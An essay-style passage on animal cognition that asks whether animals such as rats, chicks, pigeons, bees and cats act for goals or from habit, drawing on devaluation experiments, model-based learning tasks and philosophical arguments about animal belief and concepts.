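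In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then used illness to give some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free food. When tested without any food, the rats that had gone off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill and had gone off a food, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

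Raising an outcome's value also changes behaviour. In later experiments, thirsty rats made several responses that produced different flavours. Pairing one flavour with sugar, separately from the responses, made the rats more likely to make the response that had produced that flavour, again in a test that delivered nothing. Nausea or a general reluctance to work couldn't explain this increase.

The rat need not reason in steps to do this. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, describe two ways in which learned links could produce this behaviour. The thought of an outcome could call up the action that has produced it before, as wanting coffee brings to mind the walk to the kitchen. Or the thought of a possible action could call up its outcome, which the animal then evaluates. De Wit and Dickinson think the second route matters most for choosing actions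 that fit current needs. Either way the animal represents the outcome, so a purely associative account can still include a goal.

### When the pressing becomes a habit

Adams found in 1982 that the effect could disappear with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after he gave them an aversion to the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as they would have without the aversion. Learning researchers would say their pressing had become a habit.

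Two systems are usually thought to control the action. One depends on the expected outcome, while the other strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, as the formula for V does. De Wit and colleagues describe practice as shifting the balance of control from the first system toward the second. The pressing may look the same before and after this shift.

The pattern of reward also affects how sensitive behavior is to devaluation. In 1983 Dickinson and two colleagues compared rats that got food after a certain number of presses with rats that got food for a press made after enough time had passed. Devaluation reduced pressing less in the timed group. Those rats gained little by pressing faster, so they experienced only a weak relation between how much they pressed and how much food they got. Many cat owners unknowingly reward meowing in a similar way, ignoring it while they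 finish what they are doing and opening the door when they next get up. Ten years of this could well produce a habit even in a cat that once meowed in order to go out.

But continued pressing does not prove that a rat has a habit. The experimenter has failed to find a difference, which could also happen because the aversion was weak or the rat could not tell two foods apart. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that habits are harder to demonstrate than most theories of habit suggest.

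### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation changes the desire and leaves the belief alone. To test the belief, the experimenter changes what the action brings about. One measure of the link is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose that the rat gets food with a probability of 0.1 in any second in which it presses, and never otherwise. Then ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter adds free food with a probability of 0.1 in every second without a press, ΔP drops to zero, and pressing no longer affects how much food arrives.

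The formula for V predicts no change here, because V is updated only after a press and presses are rewarded as often as before. But when Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press for water in 1980, they pressed less once water came just as often without pressing. That could be because a rat that is drinking free water is less thirsty and has less time to press. Balleine and Dickinson controlled for this in 1998 by training rats on two actions that earned two different foods, then providing one of the foods freely as well. The rats cut back more on the action that earned the free food, though reduced hunger and lost time should have affected both actions.

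A harsher version of the test makes the action prevent the outcome. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat with a habit should keep pressing even when pressing prevents the food from coming, while a rat with a goal should stop pressing.

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Wayne Hershberger (1986) tried something like this with 40 hungry chicks. Starting a few days after they hatched, he put them one at a time in a straight alley with a food cup they knew. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. A chick that walked 10 cm towards the cup ended up 10 cm further from it, so the only way to reach the cup was to walk away from it. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they just had to walk further than usual to reach it. Within each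 group, only the cup moved for half the chicks, and everything they could see moved for the rest.

Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. The chicks that had to walk away reached the food in 22% of trials when all their surroundings moved and in 35% when only the cup did. The corresponding figures for the other chicks were 94% and 99%. Half of the chicks in the hardest condition never managed four successes in a row, even when they started 7.6 cm from the cup. They were not weak or slow, and some ran so hard after the cup that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the motor off on the last day, the same chicks reached the cup in at least 97% of trials.

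If a chick approached because it believed approaching would get it the food, a hundred trials should have changed that belief. For Heyes and Dickinson, this kind of approach fails the belief criterion. Hershberger explained it as feedback control, in which a chick selects what it wants to see looming larger and its muscles automatically reduce the difference between that and what it sees. Reversing the effect of the chick's movements therefore made each correction increase the error. The two explanations are compatible, because a device such as a thermostat can correct errors without representing what its corrections bring about.

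One chick did much better, failing only six of its last 60 trials. It moved sideways with its head up, apparently ignoring the cup, until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was straight in front of it, and only then looked down. If it looked down too early, it chased the cup away like the others. Hershberger also accepted that a system of this sort might eventually reorganise itself, so his experiment is better evidence about very young chicks than about hens.

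The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still have believed that approach works, since a food rate of about 30% might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a pigeon that pecked at a small visual stimulus that had reliably come before food. The procedure was then changed so that any peck cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the stimulus came before food again, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but it set off the pecking each time.

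Approaching something that has come before food, even eagerly, may therefore be a poor sign of a goal. For example, a cat's running to the door may be weak evidence that it has a goal.

### People whose habits would not form

The rat experiments gave psychologists a clear prediction that enough practice would make a person's action insensitive to the value of its outcome. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to confirm this in a study of 31 people. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

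De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through practice, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, and failed every time. In one of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. A white shape on the left of the screen meant a shock to the left wrist unless they pressed the left pedal in time, and the same went for the right. One group had two practice trials with each signal, and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine and told the students so. Students with a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but the group that had practiced more was no more likely to do this.

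Two other teams, one working across several laboratories, also found no effect of training length with Tricomi's task. But when they classified participants by their behavior, they found that most people in both training groups had not reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack. They concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of those people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it right away, so they could earn some for later, or press because they were bored. An average fall in how pleasant people rate a food also doesn't show that it fell for everyone. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money, and devalued an outcome by making it cost money. Of 107 participants, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The length of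 training made no difference, and most people now adjusted their responses. People were more likely to seem to have habits if the devaluation had worked badly for them or they had misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier teams' data, people were also more likely to seem to have habits if the devaluation had worked badly for them.

Their explanation seems better because it predicts who will appear to have a habit. But it doesn't show that people lack habits. In experiments that force people to respond very quickly, they show habits that they suppress when they have longer to prepare. The standard test gives people time to think, which hides their habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that the test of the link between action and outcome also fails to detect habits in people.

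### A fair test for the cat

Suppose an owner tries devaluation with a cat by feeding it until it is full. If the cat then ignores the door to the pantry where it gets chicken but still goes to the garden door, this doesn't show that it used to go to the pantry door in order to get chicken. The pantry door has come before chicken many times and may itself have become attractive to a hungry cat, like the stimulus the pigeon pecked. The meal could have reduced that attraction directly. Butterfill, in *Lecture 16*, distinguishes hunger, thirst and disgust, which can act directly on responses to a stimulus, from preferences, which work through what an action leads to, and comparing the two doors doesn't separate their effects.

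A better test has both actions at the same spot. Suppose the owner fixes a small lever to the wall beside a cat flap, and the cat can push it left or right with a paw. Pushing left unlocks the flap to a fenced run in the garden, and pushing right drops a piece of chicken. The lever's location, look and smell are the same for both pushes, so the attraction of the spot can't explain why the cat pushes one way more than the other. Nobody should be in view, because a cat that can see a person may rub against whatever is nearest, as Guthrie's cats apparently did. If several cats are tested, pushing left should drop the chicken for half of them.

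The owner trains both pushes equally, always when the cat is hungry and has been indoors for hours. She then feeds it chicken from a bowl in another room until it refuses more, takes it back to the lever, and counts its pushes for three minutes while neither direction does anything. On other days she retrains it, then tests it in the other conditions below. Each prediction is relative to a baseline test in which the cat is hungry and has been indoors for hours, and the lever also does nothing, because any cat will push less as its pushes fail.

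| Before the test | Each push depends on its outcome | Both pushes are habits | Hunger is part of the trigger for the chicken push | A meal makes the cat sluggish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full of chicken, indoors for hours | Chicken push falls; garden push holds | Neither changes | Chicken push falls; garden push holds | Both fall |
| Hungry, just back from a long time outdoors | Garden push falls; chicken push holds | Neither changes | Neither changes | Neither changes |
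| Equally full, but of fish; indoors for hours | Chicken push falls less than after chicken | Neither changes | Chicken push falls as much as after chicken | Both fall |

The first row can't separate a goal from a trigger that includes hunger, though most people would think of it as the whole test. Suppose the owner had trained the cat both when it was hungry and when it was full. If a piece of chicken counts as r = 1 for a hungry cat and 0.2 for a full one, the strength of the chicken push settles near 1 when the cat is hungry and near 0.2 when it is full. Hunger has become a stimulus, so after a meal the cat will make the garden push instead, without representing chicken at all. Training only when the cat is hungry prevents this, because the cat never learns how rewarding the chicken push is on a full stomach.

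The second row doesn't quite settle the matter either, since a long spell indoors could be part of the trigger for the garden push. The fish helps because it separates hunger from the wish for one particular food. It works only if the cat, when full of fish, will still eat some chicken, and the owner can check that with a bowl after the test. Rats have passed tests of this kind. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain for two different foods, and devalued a food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. (Damage to one brain region weakened the effect.)

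A cat that has a goal could still fail this test, because an animal may have to learn what an outcome is worth in its new state. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that had learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar solution. When Dickinson and a colleague made them thirsty instead, their pressing changed only if they had previously consumed sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full pressed less only if they had previously eaten the food while full. Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991, in a passage that Butterfill quotes, that rats worked less for a food that had been paired with sickness only if they had encountered it again after the pairing.

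A person who was sick after eating prawns may order them again and discover only when the plate arrives that they now disgust her. The prawns had already lost their appeal, but she did not know this when she ordered. Researchers call this kind of discovery incentive learning.

The cat therefore has to eat the chicken while it is full, but must never use the lever in that state. Feeding it from a bowl until it refuses more meets both conditions. The same caution applies to the cat that met the dog. If somebody had only frightened it with the smell of dog on the stairs, and it had not been back to the garden, it might keep meowing to go there.

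Even if the cat clearly passed the lever test, that would not show that its meow at the old back door is goal-directed. In 2010 Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats with two actions for two foods still adjusted to a food's new value after training long enough to turn a single action into a habit. Having a choice apparently kept the rats sensitive to the outcomes. A cat with two ways to push a lever may stay sensitive for the same reason, but it has practiced the meow for ten years with no alternative. Passing the lever test would show that this cat can act for the sake of being outside. By Morgan's own qualification to his canon, that would be independent evidence for interpreting the meow.

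### Can a cat fail the test and still want to go out?

Allen and Bekoff thought no experiment of this kind could confirm or refute a claim about what an animal wants. They relied on the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that we can test hypotheses only in groups. If the well-fed cat keeps pushing for chicken, we can give up the claim that it pushes because it wants chicken, but we can equally well suppose that it is storing up chicken for later or has not noticed that it is full. Allen and Bekoff also complained that Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to how animals evolved and live in the wild.

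Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never claimed a single experiment could be decisive. They had used the thirsty rats to show how easily a researcher could reach a false negative. They were offering practical criteria, and thought some were urgently needed because people so readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Without some idea of when such explanations are unacceptable, nothing stops anyone from applying them to sunflowers that turn towards the sun or mimosa leaves that fold when touched. Behaviour that suits an animal's natural surroundings doesn't show that the animal has a goal, since evolution can make a triggered response fit those surroundings just as well. To tell goal-directed behaviour from a triggered response, the experimenter has to break the usual relation between what an animal does and what follows.

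Quine's point is right, but some rescues are better than others. The owner can test whether the cat has noticed that it is full by offering it chicken. Start again with an invented probability of 0.3 that the cat's pushes depend on their outcomes. Suppose a cat with goals shows the full pattern in the table with a probability of only 0.6, because the devaluation may not have worked, and a cat without goals shows it with a probability of 0.05. Seeing the full pattern then raises the probability that the cat has goals from 0.3 to about 0.84, and not seeing it lowers the probability to about 0.15. If the owner first makes sure that the cat refuses chicken, and this raises the 0.6 to 0.9, not seeing the pattern lowers the probability to about 0.04.

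Someone who thinks the cat has goals can always find another excuse for a failed test, but each excuse the owner rules out in advance makes the next failure stronger evidence against goals. In the human studies, much of the apparent habit disappeared once researchers checked whether people still wanted the snack.

### Stored values and predictions

Computer scientists who build learning programs have their own version of the distinction. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, based on how well that action has turned out, and picks the action with the highest value. The formula for V is about the simplest example. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and works out the rest when it has to choose:

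value of pressing = P(pellet | press) × worth of a pellet

If a pellet becomes worthless, the value a model-based learner computes for pressing the lever falls to zero at once, before it has pressed again. A model-free learner's stored value doesn't change until the next press, because it doesn't record what the reward was. Outcome devaluation therefore tests for model-based learning, but the test is slow. An experimenter may train an animal for weeks and get only a few minutes of useful data, because the animal soon learns that the lever no longer delivers pellets.

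In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published the two-step task, which tests the same thing on trial after trial. A person first chooses A or B. A leads to place X with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise to place Y. B leads to Y with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise to X. At X or Y the person makes another choice and may win money, and the chances of winning drift slowly over time.

The informative trials are those in which something unusual happens. Suppose every stored value starts at 0.5, with a = 0.2, and a person chooses A, lands at Y, which happens only 30% of the time after A, and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.6, because A was followed by a win, and is now more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises the value of Y to 0.6 instead. It then calculates the value of A as 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and the value of B as 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 =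 0.57, so it should switch to B, which is more likely to lead to Y. People in the experiment showed a mix of both patterns.

The task became popular with animal researchers, but in 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed how its results could mislead. They simulated learners that never predict where an action leads. These learners instead treat what happened on the last trial as a stimulus, and keep a separate set of values for each kind of event, such as "just won at Y" or "just lost at X".

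Suppose the learner wins on 80% of visits to one place and 20% of visits to the other, and the places swap only occasionally. While Y is the good place, choosing B wins with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and choosing A with a probability of 0.38. If the learner visits Y about equally often in good and bad periods, a win at Y means there is an 80% chance that Y is the good place. After a win at Y, then, B will win about 57% of the time and A about 43%. With enough trials, the stored values under "just won at Y" settle near these figures, and the learner picks B, even when A brought it to Y. A learner with only a longer list of triggers therefore behaves just like a planner on the trials that were supposed to reveal planning.

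Akam, Costa and Dayan also found a simpler problem. Small changes to the task can make an ordinary model-free learner look like a planner in the usual analysis, which compares each choice with the one before. They confirmed that correcting the analysis fixes this, but the elaborate habits can still look like planning after the correction. The risk is greatest with animals. They can't be told the rules, so they may need thousands of trials to learn the task, which is also enough to learn the list.

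Devaluation could show whether an animal is planning or using the list. Suppose X gives juice and Y gives chocolate, and the experimenter lets the animal eat chocolate elsewhere until it refuses more. Back at the task, a planner should avoid B even if it has just won at Y. A learner with the list should keep choosing B, since none of its entries includes chocolate. The experimenter could run this test only a few times before the animal learned new entries for it, so the data would again be scarce, which is the problem the two-step task was meant to solve.

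## Work out what the goal is about

Suppose the cat passes the lever test, and pushes left only when it wants what the left push brings. That push brings an open flap, access to the outside, some distance from the children, and a way to the hedge where the cat once caught a mouse. The owner will say that the cat wants to be outside, but it might want any of these.

In *Animal mindreading*, Heyes (2014) points out that an animal that prefers one option may be responding to any difference it can detect between the options. She recommends training the animal and then giving it transfer tests that separate those differences. In a 1990 experiment she discusses, one trainer watched as food went under one of four cups, and another came in afterwards. Each then pointed at a cup, and two chimpanzees learned to choose the cup that the watcher pointed at. They might have understood that the watcher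 knew where the food was, or just favoured whoever had been in the room. In the transfer test, both trainers stayed in the room, one with a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees still favoured the trainer who could see, but in the first five they chose at chance, so they had probably learned during the test to choose the trainer without the bag.

### Door, garden, company or hedge

When the cat meows, its goal could be to have the door open, to be outside, to have the owner's company, or to reach the hedge it remembers. These four goals form six pairs, and a different observation separates the two goals in each pair.

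| Possible goals | What the owner does | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Open door, or being outside | Opens the door but leaves a mesh gate across the doorway | A cat that wants the door open stops meowing; a cat that wants to be outside carries on |
| Open door, or company | Opens the door by remote control from another room | The first cat stops; the second goes to find the owner |
| Open door, or the hedge | Lets the cat reach the hedge through a window while the door stays shut | The first cat comes back and meows at the door; the second stays at the hedge |
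| Being outside, or company | Opens the door and sits down again indoors | The first cat leaves; the second stays with the owner |
| Being outside, or the hedge | Lets the cat into a fenced yard with no way through to the hedge | The first cat settles; the second looks for a way through |
| Company, or the hedge | Walks into the garden with the cat, away from the hedge | The first cat follows; the second goes to the hedge |

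One of these goals can also be a step towards another. A cat may want the door open so that it can be outside, and want to be outside so that it can reach the hedge. The mesh gate tests whether an open door is enough. If the cat keeps meowing at the mesh, the open door was at most a step towards another goal.

Some cats meow until the door opens and then sit on the doorstep. Such a cat may have wanted only an open door, or it may have wanted to go out until it smelled the rain. To help find out which, the owner can record the weather and what the cat does. If the cat goes out on dry days and sits on the step on wet ones, it probably wants to be outside in dry weather.

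Each candidate goal can be divided further. If the cat goes to the hedge, it may be heading for a particular place or for anything that looks like that hedge. If the hedge is in pots, the owner could move it ten metres while the cat is indoors and see where the cat goes first.

### Where behaviour stops deciding

Sometimes nothing the cat could do would distinguish two descriptions of its goal. If the cat is always either inside or outside, "to be outside" and "to be no longer inside" are an example. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare this to language, where two differently worded sentences can report the same event. Wanting to eat out less and wanting to cook at home more are different representations of nearly the same goal, because they favour nearly the same behaviour.

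The numbers that researchers use to describe preferences have the same limitation. Suppose the garden is worth 10 to the cat, the sofa 4 and the kitchen 2. Doubling each number and adding 3 gives 23, 11 and 7, which keeps the places in the same order. It also preserves the cat's preferences about gambles. An even chance of the garden or the kitchen is worth 6 on the old scale and 15 on the new one, so it beats the sofa on both. The number 10 means nothing by itself, because no choice the cat makes could show which set of numbers is right.

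Behaviour can also fail to show whether an animal has one goal or several. Abel and Ho discuss a result that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 about adding small rewards for progress. Suppose the hedge is three steps from the door, and the cat gains 1 for each step nearer and loses 1 for each step further away. However much it wanders, its gains and losses will add up to 3 when it arrives, so they can't change which route it takes. An observer who sees only the routes can't tell whether the cat values getting nearer as well as reaching the hedge. If the cat lost nothing for stepping away, the observer could tell, because the cat would do best to walk back and forth for ever.

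Two representations of a goal can imply the same preferences but may differ in how easy they are to use. As Abel and Ho point out, it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid. These differences are worth looking for because they could affect how fast an animal learns or what mistakes it makes when hurried. But once an animal has learned a situation thoroughly, its choices may not reveal them.

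### The dog under the oak

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask for the exact content of an animal's thoughts. In 1973 Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm agreed that we would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, but denied that the dog has the thought that it did. Having a thought, in his sense, means formulating a proposition, which is something a person could state and judge true or false.

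Malcolm's view is less sceptical than it sounds, because he accepts that the dog can think in the everyday sense. An experiment could test whether it does by having the cat call from the maple after the dog loses sight of it near the oak. If losing sight of a cat near a trunk triggers barking at that trunk, the dog should keep barking at the oak. If the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, it should go to the maple.

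Donald Davidson used the same story to ask how we should describe what the dog thinks. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last week. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree? This is harder to answer for a dog than for a person, who can tell us, but some descriptions are easy to rule out. If the dog can't tell old trees from young ones, it isn't thinking about the tree's age. We can check whether it is relying on last week's chase with a transfer test, using a tree the cat has never climbed.

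### Fido's bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, gives a harder version of the problem. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. We would naturally explain this by saying that Fido believes there is a bone there and wants it. Stich argues that we can't credit Fido with any beliefs about bones, because he knows too little about them. Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the collarbone of a blue whale, and he couldn't learn to tell a real bone from a good plastic one with the right flavour. We wouldn't credit a person that ignorant with beliefs about bones. The same argument applies to beliefs about meat, yards and burying. If we can't say what Fido believes, it is hard to see how his beliefs explain anything.

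The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that Fido has dog concepts that pick out roughly the same things as ours, and that psychologists might discover their exact content after generations of work. Stich imagines that they produce a full list of the shapes, textures and molecules that make Fido treat something as a bone. He thinks the list still wouldn't tell us what Fido believes. "Fido believes there is an object with this molecular structure in front of him" is a worse description than "Fido believes there is a bone", because Fido knows no chemistry. In Stich's view, we can state someone's belief only if they share a large network of our other beliefs.

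Allen thinks arguments like this are weak. He sees no reason why a long English description, based on good data about what dogs and people can tell apart, couldn't capture what a dog believes. The description would use a word like "squirrel" and then cancel the implications that aren't part of the dog's belief, such as that squirrels are related to rats. Stich could answer that the edited description is still ours, not Fido's thought. That may be true, but it is an objection about our sentences. A map can show where a river runs even though no sentence has exactly the same content.

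Stich himself leaves open whether animals have beliefs, and he ends with his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Our distant descendants may hold scientific theories so unlike ours that we couldn't state them, and it would be perverse to conclude that they believe nothing. He thinks our ordinary idea of belief combines a state that interacts with perception and desire in the right way and a content that we can express. Animals may have the state without the expressible content, and he doesn't think the ordinary idea settles whether that counts as belief.

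In *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, Hutto (2013) argues that the most basic kind of believing, which people share with animals, has no content that could be true or false. *Animal Belief* (1998) raises a different doubt, using the example of a dog that rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic. The best explanation may be that the dog believed the plastic was a bone, but according to the paper, this explanation can be useful even if the dog didn't literally have that belief.

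We can avoid much of this by describing what would satisfy the cat's goal, as the six observations do, without asking which English sentence the cat would accept. An owner who finds that the cat settles in any open-air place without strange dogs, and keeps trying when it is anywhere else, knows a good deal about what it wants. "To be outside" is a fair short label for this goal, but it doesn't imply that the cat knows what a garden is for.

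### Does belief need the concept of belief?

Davidson had a more ambitious argument that would rule out beliefs in any animal without language. He held that nobody can believe something without understanding that it might be false. His example is a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, reaches in, finds nothing and is surprised. To be surprised, the man has to notice a difference between what he believed and what is true, and Davidson thought this required the concept of a belief. He argued that only creatures that communicate in language can acquire that concept.

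*Donald Davidson*, a set of lecture notes by Murphy, explains the last step with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to react to the other's scream as well as to lions. One day, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as though it were a gazelle, and the other can see that this response doesn't fit. A monkey on its own could make the same error and suffer for it but, on Davidson's view, would never get the idea of a mistake. The notes also describe a male wasp that tries to mate with an orchid shaped like a female wasp. It is hard to say whether the wasp has made a mistake, because nothing it does shows whether its goal is to mate or to have offspring.

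Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and no single meaning makes all of Davidson's premises true. If it means the full idea that other people can have false beliefs, it is too much to require, because most three-year-olds fail the standard tests of that idea yet plainly have beliefs. If it means only some grasp that the world can differ from what one expected, Davidson needs a further reason to think animals lack it.

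Some animals do react when the world differs from what they expected. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. The monkey, which would usually eat lettuce, often left it, searched around the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people present. So it was looking for banana, not just any food. A defender of Davidson could say that the monkey only detected a mismatch and had no thought about its own error. But if that reaction counts as surprise, then surprise doesn't require the concept of belief, and anyone who reserves the word for people has to explain why a creature must be capable of surprise to have beliefs.

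Roskies also questions why language should be the only evidence of beliefs. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease even though some people have one without the other. Sensible, predictable behaviour could be evidence of beliefs in the same way. Davidson would interpret the behaviour of a person who happened to be silent, so he needs a separate reason for refusing to interpret a cat's.

Even if Davidson were right about belief, animals could still have goals. In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) argues that the idea of an agent acting to bring something about is more basic than the idea of belief, and supports this with research on infants. In one study, twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a cartoon circle jump over an obstacle to reach another circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it took the straight path. They seemed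 to expect it to take the efficient route to its goal, though psychologists don't think children of that age attribute beliefs. This is evidence about how people understand goals, and doesn't show that any particular animal has one. But it suggests that "the cat is trying to get outside" can make sense to someone undecided about what cats believe.

### What counts as having a concept

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen reject both Stich's argument and Davidson's, partly because both arguments set a standard that people's own beliefs often fail to meet. Many people, for example, believe they have caught a virus but can't say how a virus differs from a bacterium. Starzak and Newen think belief comes in degrees, and it is natural to say the same of concepts. Several philosophers have proposed conditions that an animal could meet to a greater or lesser extent.

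In 1999 Colin Allen suggested that it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of some kind of thing, such as trees, if it meets three conditions:

- it systematically sorts some trees from some things that are not trees;
- it can notice some of its own sorting errors;
- it can learn to sort better because it notices them.

The condition about noticing errors captures part of what Davidson wanted without requiring language. One could test for it by letting an animal change its answer before it finds out whether it was right. Suppose its first answers are right 70% of the time. If it changed its mind at random, about 70% of its changes would abandon a right answer. An animal that notices errors should mostly change wrong answers, and it should then improve even in a series of trials without food or other feedback.

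The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. He called this the generality constraint. If a cat can represent that the owner is in the garden and that the food is behind the sofa, it should also be able to represent that the food is in the garden. Someone with ideas of four things and five places can combine these nine ideas into 4 × 5 = 20 such thoughts, whereas an animal that learned each fact as a separate whole would have to learn 20 facts.

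Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp draw different conclusions about animals from this. Carruthers thinks requiring every combination is too strict, and that a concept only has to combine with some others. He argued in 2009 that honeybees meet this weaker condition, since they combine information about what is where with directions and distances, and use it for different purposes. Camp thinks a creature has conceptual thought to the extent that it can recombine its concepts and also entertain many of the resulting thoughts when nothing in front of it prompts them. A bee that combined places and foods only when it met one of them or was about to fly there would do poorly by that standard. Carruthers and Camp could agree on the facts about bees, so part of their disagreement is about how much recombination to call conceptual.

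Starzak and Newen use similar conditions. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), an animal with beliefs can use the same information for different purposes, as when it knows where food is and either eats it or hides it. It can also process the parts of the information separately and recombine them in new ways. Rats seem able to do this. In a study that Stephanie Babb and Jonathon Crystal reported in 2006, rats learned which kinds of food would be where in a maze after a long wait. When the researchers made one flavour less attractive, the rats visited its location less often but did not similarly avoid the other places. They had apparently combined what the food was and where it would be with how much they now wanted it.

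### Pigeons that sorted photographs

Researchers have mostly studied the first of Allen's conditions. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed five hungry pigeons colour slides from a collection of more than 1,200. About half the slides included at least one person. The people might be near or far, clothed or naked, alone or in a crowd, or partly behind a tree. Pecking sometimes brought food if the slide showed a person, but never otherwise. Within about ten sessions the birds were pecking faster at the slides with people, including slides they had never seen before. They sometimes missed a person who was mostly hidden, and sometimes pecked at cars, boats and houses, which often appear in pictures with people.

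Testing whether pigeons have a concept of a person requires new slides, because a pigeon could do well on familiar pictures of people by memorising them. In 1984 William Vaughan and Sharon Greene reported that pigeons could learn to sort 320 slides that the experimenters had grouped arbitrarily, and that they remembered much of this two years later.

Later studies showed that an animal can succeed with new pictures by responding to something simpler than the presence of a person. Michael D'Amato and Paul van Sant gave a similar task to capuchin monkeys in 1988, and the monkeys also did well with new slides. But they mistook a slice of watermelon and a hyena carrying a dead flamingo for people, apparently because both pictures contained a reddish patch. In 1999 Nikolaus Troje, Ludwig Huber and colleagues trained pigeons to sort photographs of men's and women's faces. The birds relied mostly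 on colour and shading, and did badly when only the shapes of the faces differed.

Some pigeons may use more than patches of colour. Ulrike Aust and Huber trained pigeons on pictures of people with a part missing, such as the head, and then showed them the missing part alone. Pigeons that knew that part from living around people tended to group it with the pictures of people. Nothing in the training pictures could have taught them that, so they had probably connected the pictures with real people. This is better evidence of a concept than sorting is, because the birds applied what they had learned in one setting to another, but it doesn't show that they notice their own mistakes.

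The cat's idea of outside has the same weakness as the monkeys' idea of a person. It might consist of fresh air and the smell of soil. To test this, an owner could offer the cat a conservatory full of plants, with outdoor air coming in through a vent, and on another day a bare open courtyard.

### Same and different

Some tasks depend on how things are related, so a bee can't solve them just by remembering what things look like. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped maze past a sample, such as a blue disc. At the fork, the bees found a blue disc on one arm and a yellow one on the other, with sugar behind the disc that matched the sample. After the bees had made about 60 visits, the researchers tested them with black-and-white stripes, without further training. The bees chose the stripes that ran the same way as the sample in around 70% of trials, compared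 with the 50% expected by chance. Bees trained with odours also matched colours, and other bees learned to choose whatever differed from the sample.

Giurfa and colleagues concluded that bees have concepts of sameness and difference. The bees' behaviour could also be a triggered response. If nerve cells respond less to something the bee has just met, the bee could learn to approach whatever produces the weaker response, which would follow the sameness rule, or the stronger one, which would follow the difference rule. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a simple model of part of the insect brain that works like this, and it transferred both rules to new stimuli. The model detects that something is familiar but does not represent two things as being the same.

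Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made a general case of this kind in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They argued that animals respond to how similar things look, but only people grasp relations as such, so only people can see that two relations are alike when the things in them look nothing alike. They relied partly on experiments in which pigeons learned to sort arrays of 16 icons as all the same or all different. The birds' choices followed a measure of variety called entropy:

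H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the icons that are of kind i. Sixteen identical icons give 0, and 16 different ones give 4. Two different icons give only 1, which is nearer to 0 than to 4, and pigeons tended to treat a pair of different icons as "same". A bird that understood "different" should have found two icons as easy as sixteen. (A minority of people also sort such arrays by how varied they look, so a pigeon's doing it isn't proof that the species is incapable of anything else.)

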